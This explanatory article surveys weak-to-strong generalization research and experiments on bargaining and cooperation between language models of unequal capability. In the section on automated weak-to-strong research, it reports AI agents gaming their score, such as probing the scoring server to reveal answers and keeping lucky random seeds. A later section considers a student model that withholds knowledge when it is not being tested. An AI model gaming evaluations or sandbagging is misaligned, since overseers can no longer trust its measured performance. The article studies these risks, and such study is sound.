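This correction happens early in training if there is plenty of data. When Oh and colleagues kept training until the student fitted every label, including the wrong ones, its accuracy fell back to about the supervisor's level. Burns and colleagues had seen the same pattern on the preference task. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often peaked and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 on that task and 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct answers.

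A student that matched its supervisor's labels perfectly would only copy the supervisor. To avoid this, *Trust Functions* and similar methods change which labels the student trains on. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) instead uses the direction in which the weak model changed during its own training to adjust the size of the student's updates, without ever training the student to match the weak model.

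### When the student should overrule a label

From the student's side, a label is evidence from a source that is sometimes wrong. Take a yes-or-no question to which the student would answer yes with 70% confidence, and suppose the supervisor's label is no. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such questions, and its errors are independent of the student's, there are two ways the label could have come about:

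- The answer is yes and the supervisor is wrong, with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.
- The answer is no and the supervisor is right, with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

Consider a student model that is 70% confident the answer to a question is yes, while its supervisor, which is right 60% of the time, labels the answer no. The answer is still yes with probability 0.28/0.46, or 61%, so the student should overrule the label. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, the probability of yes falls to 37% and the student should accept the label. The student should overrule whenever its confidence is higher than the supervisor's reliability.

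In practice, nobody gives the student either number. Burns and colleagues tried a method called the auxiliary confidence loss, which blends the label with the student's own verdict:

training target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's verdict

The verdict is 1 if the student's probability for yes is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and α is usually one half. If the supervisor gives yes a probability of 30% and the student's probability is above the threshold, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student is still trained towards yes. On the language tasks with the widest gap, this method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

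The confidence loss also reinforces the student's own mistakes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) used GPT-2 to supervise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The student scored 65.9% with ordinary training and 62.2% with the confidence loss, below the supervisor's 64.9%.

Lang and colleagues instead trained the student to predict whether it knows the answer, using questions from other datasets with correct answers. When asked which disease results from an unregulated cell cycle, with "cancer" as the proposed answer, the student put its chance of judging correctly at 99.6%. When the question was what forms when certain pollutants dissolve in rain, and the proposed answer was "acid snow", it put the chance at 13.4%. If its estimate was above 80%, it trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on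 the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as supervisor, this produced a higher PGR than ordinary training on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

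Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label was correct, then kept only the labels it rated most likely to be correct. On the science and common-sense questions, the student trained on these labels did at least as well as one trained on correct answers in six of eight pairings, within statistical error. Training the network requires correct answers. These can come from a different set of questions, but the network became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

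Overruling a label makes sense only if the student's answer could be more accurate than the supervisor's. When a label records which of two replies the supervisor prefers, the supervisor may be the only authority on the correct label. A student that confidently overrules such a label replaces the supervisor's preference with its own guess at that preference.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

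A student's disagreement with its supervisor can, under certain conditions, show how much it has improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved this for tasks where the answers are numbers. Let *f* be the true answers, *w* the supervisor's labels and *s* the student's answers after training. Write D(*a*, *b*) for the average squared difference between *a* and *b*. Then:

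D(*s*, *f*) ≤ D(*w*, *f*) − D(*s*, *w*)

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the disagreement between them. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that if it can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. (This is true if training adjusts only a network's last linear layer.)
- The true function *f* is in this set.
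- The student finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's labels over all possible data.

The proof works by moving the student slightly towards the truth:

1. Since *w* − *f* = (*w* − *s*) + (*s* − *f*), squaring and averaging gives D(*w*, *f*) = D(*w*, *s*) + D(*s*, *f*) + 2C, where C is the average of (*w* − *s*)(*s* − *f*). The result follows if C isn't negative.
2. Move the student a fraction *t* of the way towards the truth, to *s* + *t*(*f* − *s*). The student could have learned this function, because the set is convex and contains *f*.
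3. The new function's squared distance from the labels is D(*s*, *w*) + 2*t*C + *t*²D(*s*, *f*).
4. This can't be less than D(*s*, *w*), because *s* was already the closest function. So 2C + *t*D(*s*, *f*) is at least 0 for every *t* between 0 and 1. As *t* shrinks to 0, this leaves C ≥ 0.

The second assumption does a lot of the work. Suppose each example has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each of which is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor's labels are 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can learn any weighted sum of *u* and *z*, but it can't detect *v*. Its closest fit is 2*u* + *z*, and its disagreement with the supervisor is the average of *v*², which is 1. Whether this disagreement is an improvement depends on the truth:

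| True answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* + *z* | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −½*u* − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |
| ½*u* + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |

Only the first row meets the assumptions. In the last row, the supervisor is right about *v* and the student discards that information. The last two rows come from Li and Cai (2026). *Accuracy Is Not Value* points out that the labels and the student are identical in both. Therefore, no amount of data without correct answers can show whether the student has become better or worse than its supervisor.

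The result can also fail when the set isn't convex. For example, a student might only be able to answer 0 to everything or 3 to everything. If the correct answer is always 0 and the supervisor's labels are all 2, the student settles on 3 because it is closer to 2. Its squared error is then 9, compared with the supervisor's 4.

Charikar and colleagues proved a looser version of the result for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited sample. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. It also covers averages of several models from a non-convex set, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

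A student flexible enough to reproduce every label does not disagree with its supervisor, so the bound does not guarantee any gain. The student needs to be able to learn the correct labels but unable, or at least slow, to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

### What the student brings from pre-training

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the concept to be learned as a direction in a *d*-dimensional space. A student that starts from a random direction has a correlation of only about 1/√*d* with the correct one, or 0.001 in a million dimensions. The paper shows that, for sufficiently hard concepts, this student learns almost nothing from an amount of data proportional to *d*, even if every label is correct. A pre-trained student can start close enough for training to move it towards the correct direction. Its error then levels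 off at a value that depends partly on the supervisor's bias.

Yao and colleagues tested this on 154 saved copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, taken at different stages of pre-training. They trained the copies to judge whether replies were helpful or harmless, using labels from models with about a billion parameters. The earliest copies did worse than these supervisors, later copies did better, and the improvement eventually stopped. Copies did better when a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from their activations before they were trained on the weak labels. This predicted success better than how well the copy predicted text.

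Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how weak labels bring out knowledge that the student has only in rough form. In their setup, pre-training narrows the right direction down to a smaller space of *s* dimensions but doesn't identify it. They proved that the student can then find it from about *s*^1.5 examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 1,000 examples when *s* = 100, however large the full space is.

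The student also keeps most of what it knew about other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can erase knowledge of related tasks. However, Awano and Suzuki assume that the supervisor has already learned the target direction almost perfectly, and they don't guarantee that the student will learn it more accurately than the supervisor did. Their theorem therefore explains how a strong model can efficiently learn a specialist's skill without losing its other skills, more than how it surpasses the specialist.

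Li and Cai proved that the most accurate of several supervisors can be the worst teacher, because the student copies only some of a supervisor's errors. In the example with three features, suppose the truth is *u* + *z*. A supervisor whose labels are *u* + *z* + 2*v* has an error of 4, but the student ends up with no error because it can't detect *v*. A supervisor whose labels are 2*u* + *z* has an error of only 1, but the student copies all of it.

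Choosing well therefore requires some correct answers. Li and Cai showed that, with *m* supervisors, at most *m* − 1 numbers remain to be estimated after using the unlabelled data, so the number of correct answers needed doesn't have to grow with the size of the student. Their proof covers only students that respond linearly to their labels, which excludes full fine-tuning of a language model.

### Nine Claude agents search for a method

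In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), a study in which AI agents looked for better ways to train on weak labels. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

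Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had an isolated workspace and could run experiments, share findings on a forum and submit predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR. The agents had no access to the correct answers. After 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, they reached a PGR of 0.97.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human PGR. Detailed instructions about how to work also held them back.

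One of their methods, EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. It uses the same calculation as the example of the supervisor that is right 60% of the time, and estimates the missing numbers from the data:

1. Ask the student, before any training, which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. Its average leaning gives a starting probability for each reply.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor errs on examples of each kind. The estimate depends on the supervisor's confidence, on how strongly and consistently the student leans one way, and on whether the two agree. Since the correct answers are missing, the method picks the error rates that best explain the labels the supervisor actually gave.
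3. Combine the starting probability with the label. If the label is unreliable, the result stays near the student's own view.
4. Train the student on these probabilities.
5. Use the trained student's predictions to repeat the estimates in steps 2 and 3, and then train it once more.

EM Posterior doesn't require known correct answers, but it can't detect a mistake that the supervisor and student share. It also depends on the student making useful predictions before training.

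Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematical answers and computer code, changing only their settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse on code, where the student's predictions before training were poorer than in mathematics.

Wen and colleagues also tried EM Posterior at production scale, training Claude Sonnet 4 to recognise helpful replies. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect their method of eliciting those preferences was too crude, because the model only chose A or B without reasoning first.

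The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the supervisor.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests to see which worked. They also worked out which programs came from the same language model, and which models made more mistakes.
- Some agents tried many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best and used that model to train the next.
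- Some changed their prediction for a single test example and checked whether the PGR went up or down, which revealed the correct answer.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used them. But even agents that didn't cheat could submit to the same test as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is probably partly a result of selection. The results on mathematics and coding tasks are better evidence that the methods work, since the agents hadn't developed them on those tasks.

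The researchers were in the weaker position here too, and they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect checking to become harder if future agents pursue high scores by methods that people can't follow.

### Supervisors faced with unfamiliar data

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of data it learned from. People will often have to label things they have seldom seen, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new type of machine. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19.

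Their repair, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each:

1. Train several weak supervisors that differ only in their random starting points.
2. Train the student first on the examples that all the supervisors label the same way, giving each supervisor equal weight.
3. Bring in the remaining examples. Alternate between adjusting the student to fit the weighted average of the labels and adjusting the weights so that the average fits the student's predictions.

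Without step 2, the student tends to favour whichever supervisor resembles its own untrained guesses. With it, the student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, although it never saw a correct answer. Jeon and colleagues compared accuracy on three sets of images:

| Images | Supervisor | Ordinary student | RAVEN with three supervisors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs from new locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
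| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from a different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

The average PGR rose from 0.02 to 0.16, so most of the gap remained. RAVEN did much better on product reviews from new reviewers, where the PGR of a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters rose from 0.30 to 0.86.

RAVEN relies on the supervisors making different mistakes. If they all misread the new scanner's images in the same way, the student learns the error from their agreement in step 2. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that different random starting points may not capture how human experts differ, though RAVEN also beat the alternatives when the supervisors had different designs or training data.

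### Imitation and hidden knowledge

A student may learn to predict what its supervisor would say instead of what is true. In the 2023 experiments, students often agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right, so they must have copied some errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 60 questions out of 100 and the student is right on those and 14 others, the student has repeated 26 mistakes and agrees with the supervisor on 86 questions.

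Burns and colleagues warned that strong models could imitate their supervisors' errors even more when the supervisors are human. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which may make human errors very easy for them to predict, whereas the large models in the experiments had no special practice at imitating small ones. The large models' pre-training data also probably included many of the test questions in some form. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out.

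Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, and that the confidence loss reduced copying further. They also used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a vision model that had learned from images without any labels. The student clearly surpassed AlexNet, so weak labels can bring out an ability that the student never saw demonstrated. Artificial errors that were easy to imitate made students worse, but the confidence loss could help even then.

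This evidence concerns students that fail to find the right answer, but a student might also know the right answer and still give the one its supervisor expects, because training rewarded that. Researchers can detect this by checking against correct answers, but weak supervision is most needed for questions where they have none. A student that could distinguish test questions from these might answer the test questions correctly and withhold what it knows on the rest. Its PGR would look as good as an honest student's, just as an AI that recognises a simulation can pass every trial. None of these experiments included a student that deliberately withheld its knowledge.

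Burns and colleagues suggested checks that don't require knowing the correct answers, such as whether a student's answers to related questions are consistent. This could expose a student that copies an inconsistent supervisor. It would be less useful against a student that imitates a supervisor whose mistakes are consistent with each other, or one capable enough to keep its own false answers consistent.

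## Bargaining between language models of unequal capability

When two AI agents negotiate for different people, neither has any authority over the other, whereas a weak supervisor at least decides what its student trains on. Any money one side saves on the price comes from the other side. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Reasoning strength here means measured capability, and experiments can measure how much money people lose when they have the weaker model.

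### A marketplace of Claude agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Each person's answers became instructions for their agent, which had $100 to spend. In December 2025, the agents posted listings on the company's Slack, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting anyone.

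The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants didn't know what differed between the runs or which one would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus run, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People then exchanged the goods.

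Since chance decided who got Haiku, Anthropic could compare the same person, and often the same object, under both models. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model made no difference:

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
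| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

These differences are substantial given a median price of $12 and a mean of about $20. In one case, the same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

The price estimates use all 782 deals from the four runs. The agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of the price difference reflects better searching rather than haggling.

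Participants then rated the fairness of their deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they saw the results of all the runs, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

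User satisfaction is poor evidence that an agent bargains well, because one person makes too few deals to notice the loss. In the run that counted, participants averaged 5.4 deals each. Losing about $2.50 on each would total roughly $14, spread over used objects with no fixed price. Outside an experiment, someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 never learns that another agent would have got $65.

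Anthropic calls the project a pilot. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and no company was trying to exploit their agents. Only 52 of them finished the survey. Both models came from the same developer, so the results can't show how a Claude agent would do against another company's model.

### Haggling over price alone

In an earlier experiment, *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models from several developers bargain with each other as buyers and sellers of real products such as electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Both agents were told the retail price, but only the buyer was told its budget and only the seller was told the wholesale cost.

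To estimate the cost of a weaker agent, the researchers started with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides and then replaced one side:

| Weaker model | Change in average price when it buys | Change in average price when it sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 2% higher | 14.1% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 2% higher | 7.6% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | About 1% higher | 6.9% lower |

The largest of these figures, 14%, is a fall in the price, although Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes it as a loss of profit. The seller's costs stay the same, so if they are 70% of the usual price, a 14% price cut removes almost half the profit.

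The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. With a GPT-3.5 seller, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, but with a GPT-3.5 buyer, it varied by up to 14.9 points between sellers. In Project Deal, the two roles mattered about equally. The difference may be because a published retail price gives buyers some protection, while a buyer can still talk a weak seller far below it.

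Some losses came from the weaker agent's own mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B had an over-budget rate of 11.8%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. In an example from Stanford HAI, a user wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, and the agent agreed to pay $900. A spending limit enforced outside the model would prevent this. Buyer agents with generous budgets also revealed them when asked and then accepted offers above the retail price, which a spending limit wouldn't prevent.

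### More surplus, less evenly divided

When two agents negotiate only about price, skill mostly decides who gets the money. Most contracts have other terms, and a good negotiator can find changes that help one side more than they hurt the other. These changes increase the surplus, the total gain from the deal.

Suppose a supplier and a customer can make a deal with a surplus of $100. Faster delivery would be worth another $60 to the customer and would cost the supplier $20, so including it raises the surplus to $140. Two mediocre agents overlook this and split the $100 equally. The customer then switches to a stronger agent, which suggests faster delivery and also bargains harder over the price:

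| Customer's agent | Surplus | Customer's share | Customer gets | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | $100 | 50% | $50 | $50 |
| Stronger, bargains moderately | $140 | 60% | $84 | $56 |
| Stronger, bargains hard | $140 | 70% | $98 | $42 |

The supplier gets a smaller share in both of the last two rows, but in the first of them it still ends up with more money than before. It ends up with less once the customer takes more than about 64% of the $140.

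In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that more capable agents produced more efficient agreements but also extracted more surplus from weaker ones. They ran more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, negotiated treaties and chose public projects to fund together. They ranked the models by LMArena Elo, a score based on people's preferences between chatbot replies. The change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current leading models. A stronger agent therefore doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

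Any claim of exploitation needs a standard of fairness. For the first two games, a Princeton thesis with the same title (2026) used the Nash bargaining solution, which is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If the supplier and customer can freely adjust the price, this solution gives them $70 each, because no other division of $140 has a product as high as 4,900. The supplier with $56 is better off than before but gets less than its fair share by this standard.

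The type of game affects how weaker agents fare, though it isn't clear which type protects them best. Zhang and colleagues report that gaps in capability disrupted treaty bargaining less than the other two games. In the thesis, signs of exploitation were clearest when agents divided items or negotiated diplomatic agreements. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably improve its results. Another version of the abstract adds that greater capability doesn't always help when the agents' interests conflict strongly.

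### When a higher-ranked model is the worse negotiator

A general ranking of models can be a poor guide to how two particular models will divide a surplus. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment for a product, but only the buyer knew the demand for it.

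More capable agents created more surplus. Before counting the cost of delay, the best models captured 98.9% of the possible surplus and the weakest tier 91.0%. The weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the top tier in none. The user of a weaker agent can catch these contracts with a simple profit calculation before signing.

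A model's developer predicted its share of the surplus better than its capability did. When the same model played both sides, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen sellers were evidently generous, and they were generous to other companies' models too. The most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when selling to those models, the lowest share among the three developers' top models. Within one family, the stronger model still did better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%.

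These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, since a trend across 30 models can have exceptions in particular pairings. They also limit what one can conclude from Project Deal, in which both models were Claude.

Patience had an even larger influence. The instructions told both agents how much each side would lose from every round of delay, and a side that loses little can hold out longer. These figures explained 90% of the variation in the division that Liang and Xu could attribute to their design. A company could therefore tell its agent to act as if it would lose less from delay than it really would. But it would have to convince a real counterparty of this, whereas the other agent in the experiment received the figures as facts. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

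Training can also outweigh size. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from an untrained copy of itself. After each deal, the buyer received this reward:

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, buying at $35 earns a reward of 15/20, or 0.75, and walking away earns 0. If the budget is below the seller's cost, any deal has a negative reward, so the buyer should walk away.

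Early in training, the buyer model opened with offers close to its whole budget. It then learned to open very low, which led to a period of deadlocks, and later to make concessions and argue for its offers. The trained buyer extracted more surplus than leading models over ten times its size, including against stronger sellers it had not faced before. Training can therefore help users of small models reduce their disadvantage in bargaining. But a seller would be wrong to judge this buyer's bargaining ability by its size or general test scores.

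Scaffolding, meaning extra software around a model that guides its work, helps weaker models most. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, used cases from an MBA negotiation course. Their scaffolding made a model keep track of what each side wanted and plan its next move. On a job offer with several terms, they measured the joint surplus on a scale on which 23 pairs of business students averaged 0.874:

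| Model on both sides | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Opus 4.5, the strong model in Project Deal, is one of the weaker ones here. Each model negotiated with itself, so the table shows that scaffolding helps weaker models create surplus, but not that they would keep more of it against GPT-5.

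Knowing the other side's priorities may not help an agent bargain. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, simulated car sales with ten terms to settle, such as price, delivery date and warranty. In some runs, they told one agent which terms mattered most to the other. The informed agents understood this and mentioned it early in their reasoning. Yet when only the seller was informed, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither was. The seller used its knowledge to accommodate the buyer without demanding enough in return. Requiring agents to write down what they would give and ask for didn't make the final agreements more efficient.

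The level 1 sender in the ultimatum game profited directly from its model of the receiver because its designers had programmed it to choose the most profitable offer. A language model, by contrast, can predict its opponent well and still use the prediction poorly.

### Better reasoners and one-shot defection

Greater capability usually at least enlarges the surplus in bargaining, but it can destroy the surplus in social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Papers on AI cooperation often state that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. The evidence for games played once comes from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025).

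They used a public goods game with four players. Each player keeps its points or contributes them to a pool, which doubles and is then shared equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of the resulting 200 back, so keeping them is better whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, all four double their points. The researchers ran 100 trials with each model:

| Model without reasoning | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
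|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same model with extended thinking | 93% |

The difference is in the same direction in all four families, although it is small for Claude. Reasoning itself seems to be a cause, since GPT-4o contributed only 33% of the time when the researchers made it reason through 15 steps first.

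In ten-round games with mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players in the same group because it kept its points while they contributed. But the more o1 players a group had, the less the group earned. Groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players averaged 740. The stronger reasoner therefore earned more than its partners, but less than it would have in a group of weaker reasoners that all cooperated.

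Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern over 15 rounds in which agents could join a group that let them reward and punish each other. Llama 3.3 contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens per round, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed 12.6 at its highest reasoning setting and 9.3 at its lowest.

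Reasoning no longer makes much difference to how newer models play one-shot games, because nearly all of them defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas. Five almost always defected, including two that don't use extended reasoning. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. However, the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, which in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma calls for defection. The result shows that newer models can work out what the instruction implies, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do without it.

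### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

If capable agents defect when they gain by it, the remedy is to change their incentives. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to do this. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the one described at the start (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and otherwise 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator).

- Repetition: the same two players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round. Against a partner that cooperates until someone defects, steady cooperation earns 10 points on average, while defecting from the start earns 3 + 4 = 7.
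- Reputation: players change partners every round but can see a partner's recent history. In one version, they also see the history of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: players can delegate their move to a mediator with a published plan. For example, it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone.
- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on their moves. For example, a defector might have to pay the other player 2. This works like a forfeited deposit, except that the money goes to the other player.

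Whatever the other player does, delegating to this mediator is never worse than playing directly, and cooperating under this contract is always better by one point. The weaker player therefore doesn't have to predict the stronger one, but it does have to trust that the mediator will follow its plan or that someone will enforce the contract. Repeated play requires no outsider, but a player still has to judge how its partner will respond, and a partner that understands the game better may extort it.

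The agents wrote their own mediators and contracts, and voted on which to use. The table gives average payoffs over the four games, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | All six models | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
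| Reputation, longer chain of histories | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 1.06 |

Contracts and mediation have the best averages, but they also produce the largest differences between models. GPT-4o, the weakest performer, trails Gemini by 0.13 under repetition and by more than 0.6 under mediation and contracts. It often failed to delegate even when delegating was plainly better, and it sometimes identified the best move in its written reasoning but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Gemini scored above 1 under contracts, which means it earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated.

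A weaker model can benefit from a contract it couldn't have written. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, and the agents accepted winning contracts at very high rates. These results are reassuring only if the weaker model can tell a fair contract from one that favours its author.

Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at encouraging cooperation. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Seeing a longer chain of histories reduced cooperation further, perhaps because the models couldn't make good use of so much information.

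Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what happens when users switch to whichever models earn more. Without a mechanism, cooperation almost disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, average payoffs rose to at least 0.99. This suggests cooperation can survive among selfish, capable agents. But part of the improvement came from the weaker models dropping out of the population. GPT-4o would have earned only 0.25 against the final population under mediation, so mediation did little for anyone who still had to rely on that model.

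### Language models that read each other's programs

Agents could also read each other's strategies, as in the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma. Proof-based programs such as FairBot can cooperate only with opponents that are easy to reason about. Language models can read almost any program, but they can misread it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models predict a strategy's behavior from its code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Qwen2.5-7B was right 56% of the time on the original code, and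 75% when told to reason step by step. All models did worse on strategies that use randomness.

An agent that cooperated whenever o4-mini predicted cooperation would therefore act on a wrong prediction about one time in eight. The test is also easier than the real task, because a program that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator might still defect against the program reading it.

The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write Python programs to play against each other. After every ten-round game, each agent could read the opponent's last program and revise its own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote programs that used feints and tried to exploit opponents, but they didn't substantially outscore them. Since every agent was the same model, the experiment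 can't show whether a much stronger model could hide a trap in its program from a weaker one.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced the programs with short strategy descriptions written in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, either keeps all 60 units or splits them equally with the other. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' descriptions and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself.

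The winner, Mirror, shares with exactly those players that would share with it. Eight of the nine dictators shared with Mirror, but only one shared with the strategy that always takes everything, which finished last. The strategy that always shares came second to last because it gave to the taker and some conditional strategies took from it. The game assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses from giving one. This makes it well worth sharing to earn a good reputation.

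When Mirror meets its copy, "both share" and "both take" fit the description equally well. Löb's theorem resolves the same ambiguity for two FairBots, but here the model that interpreted the strategies simply chose sharing.

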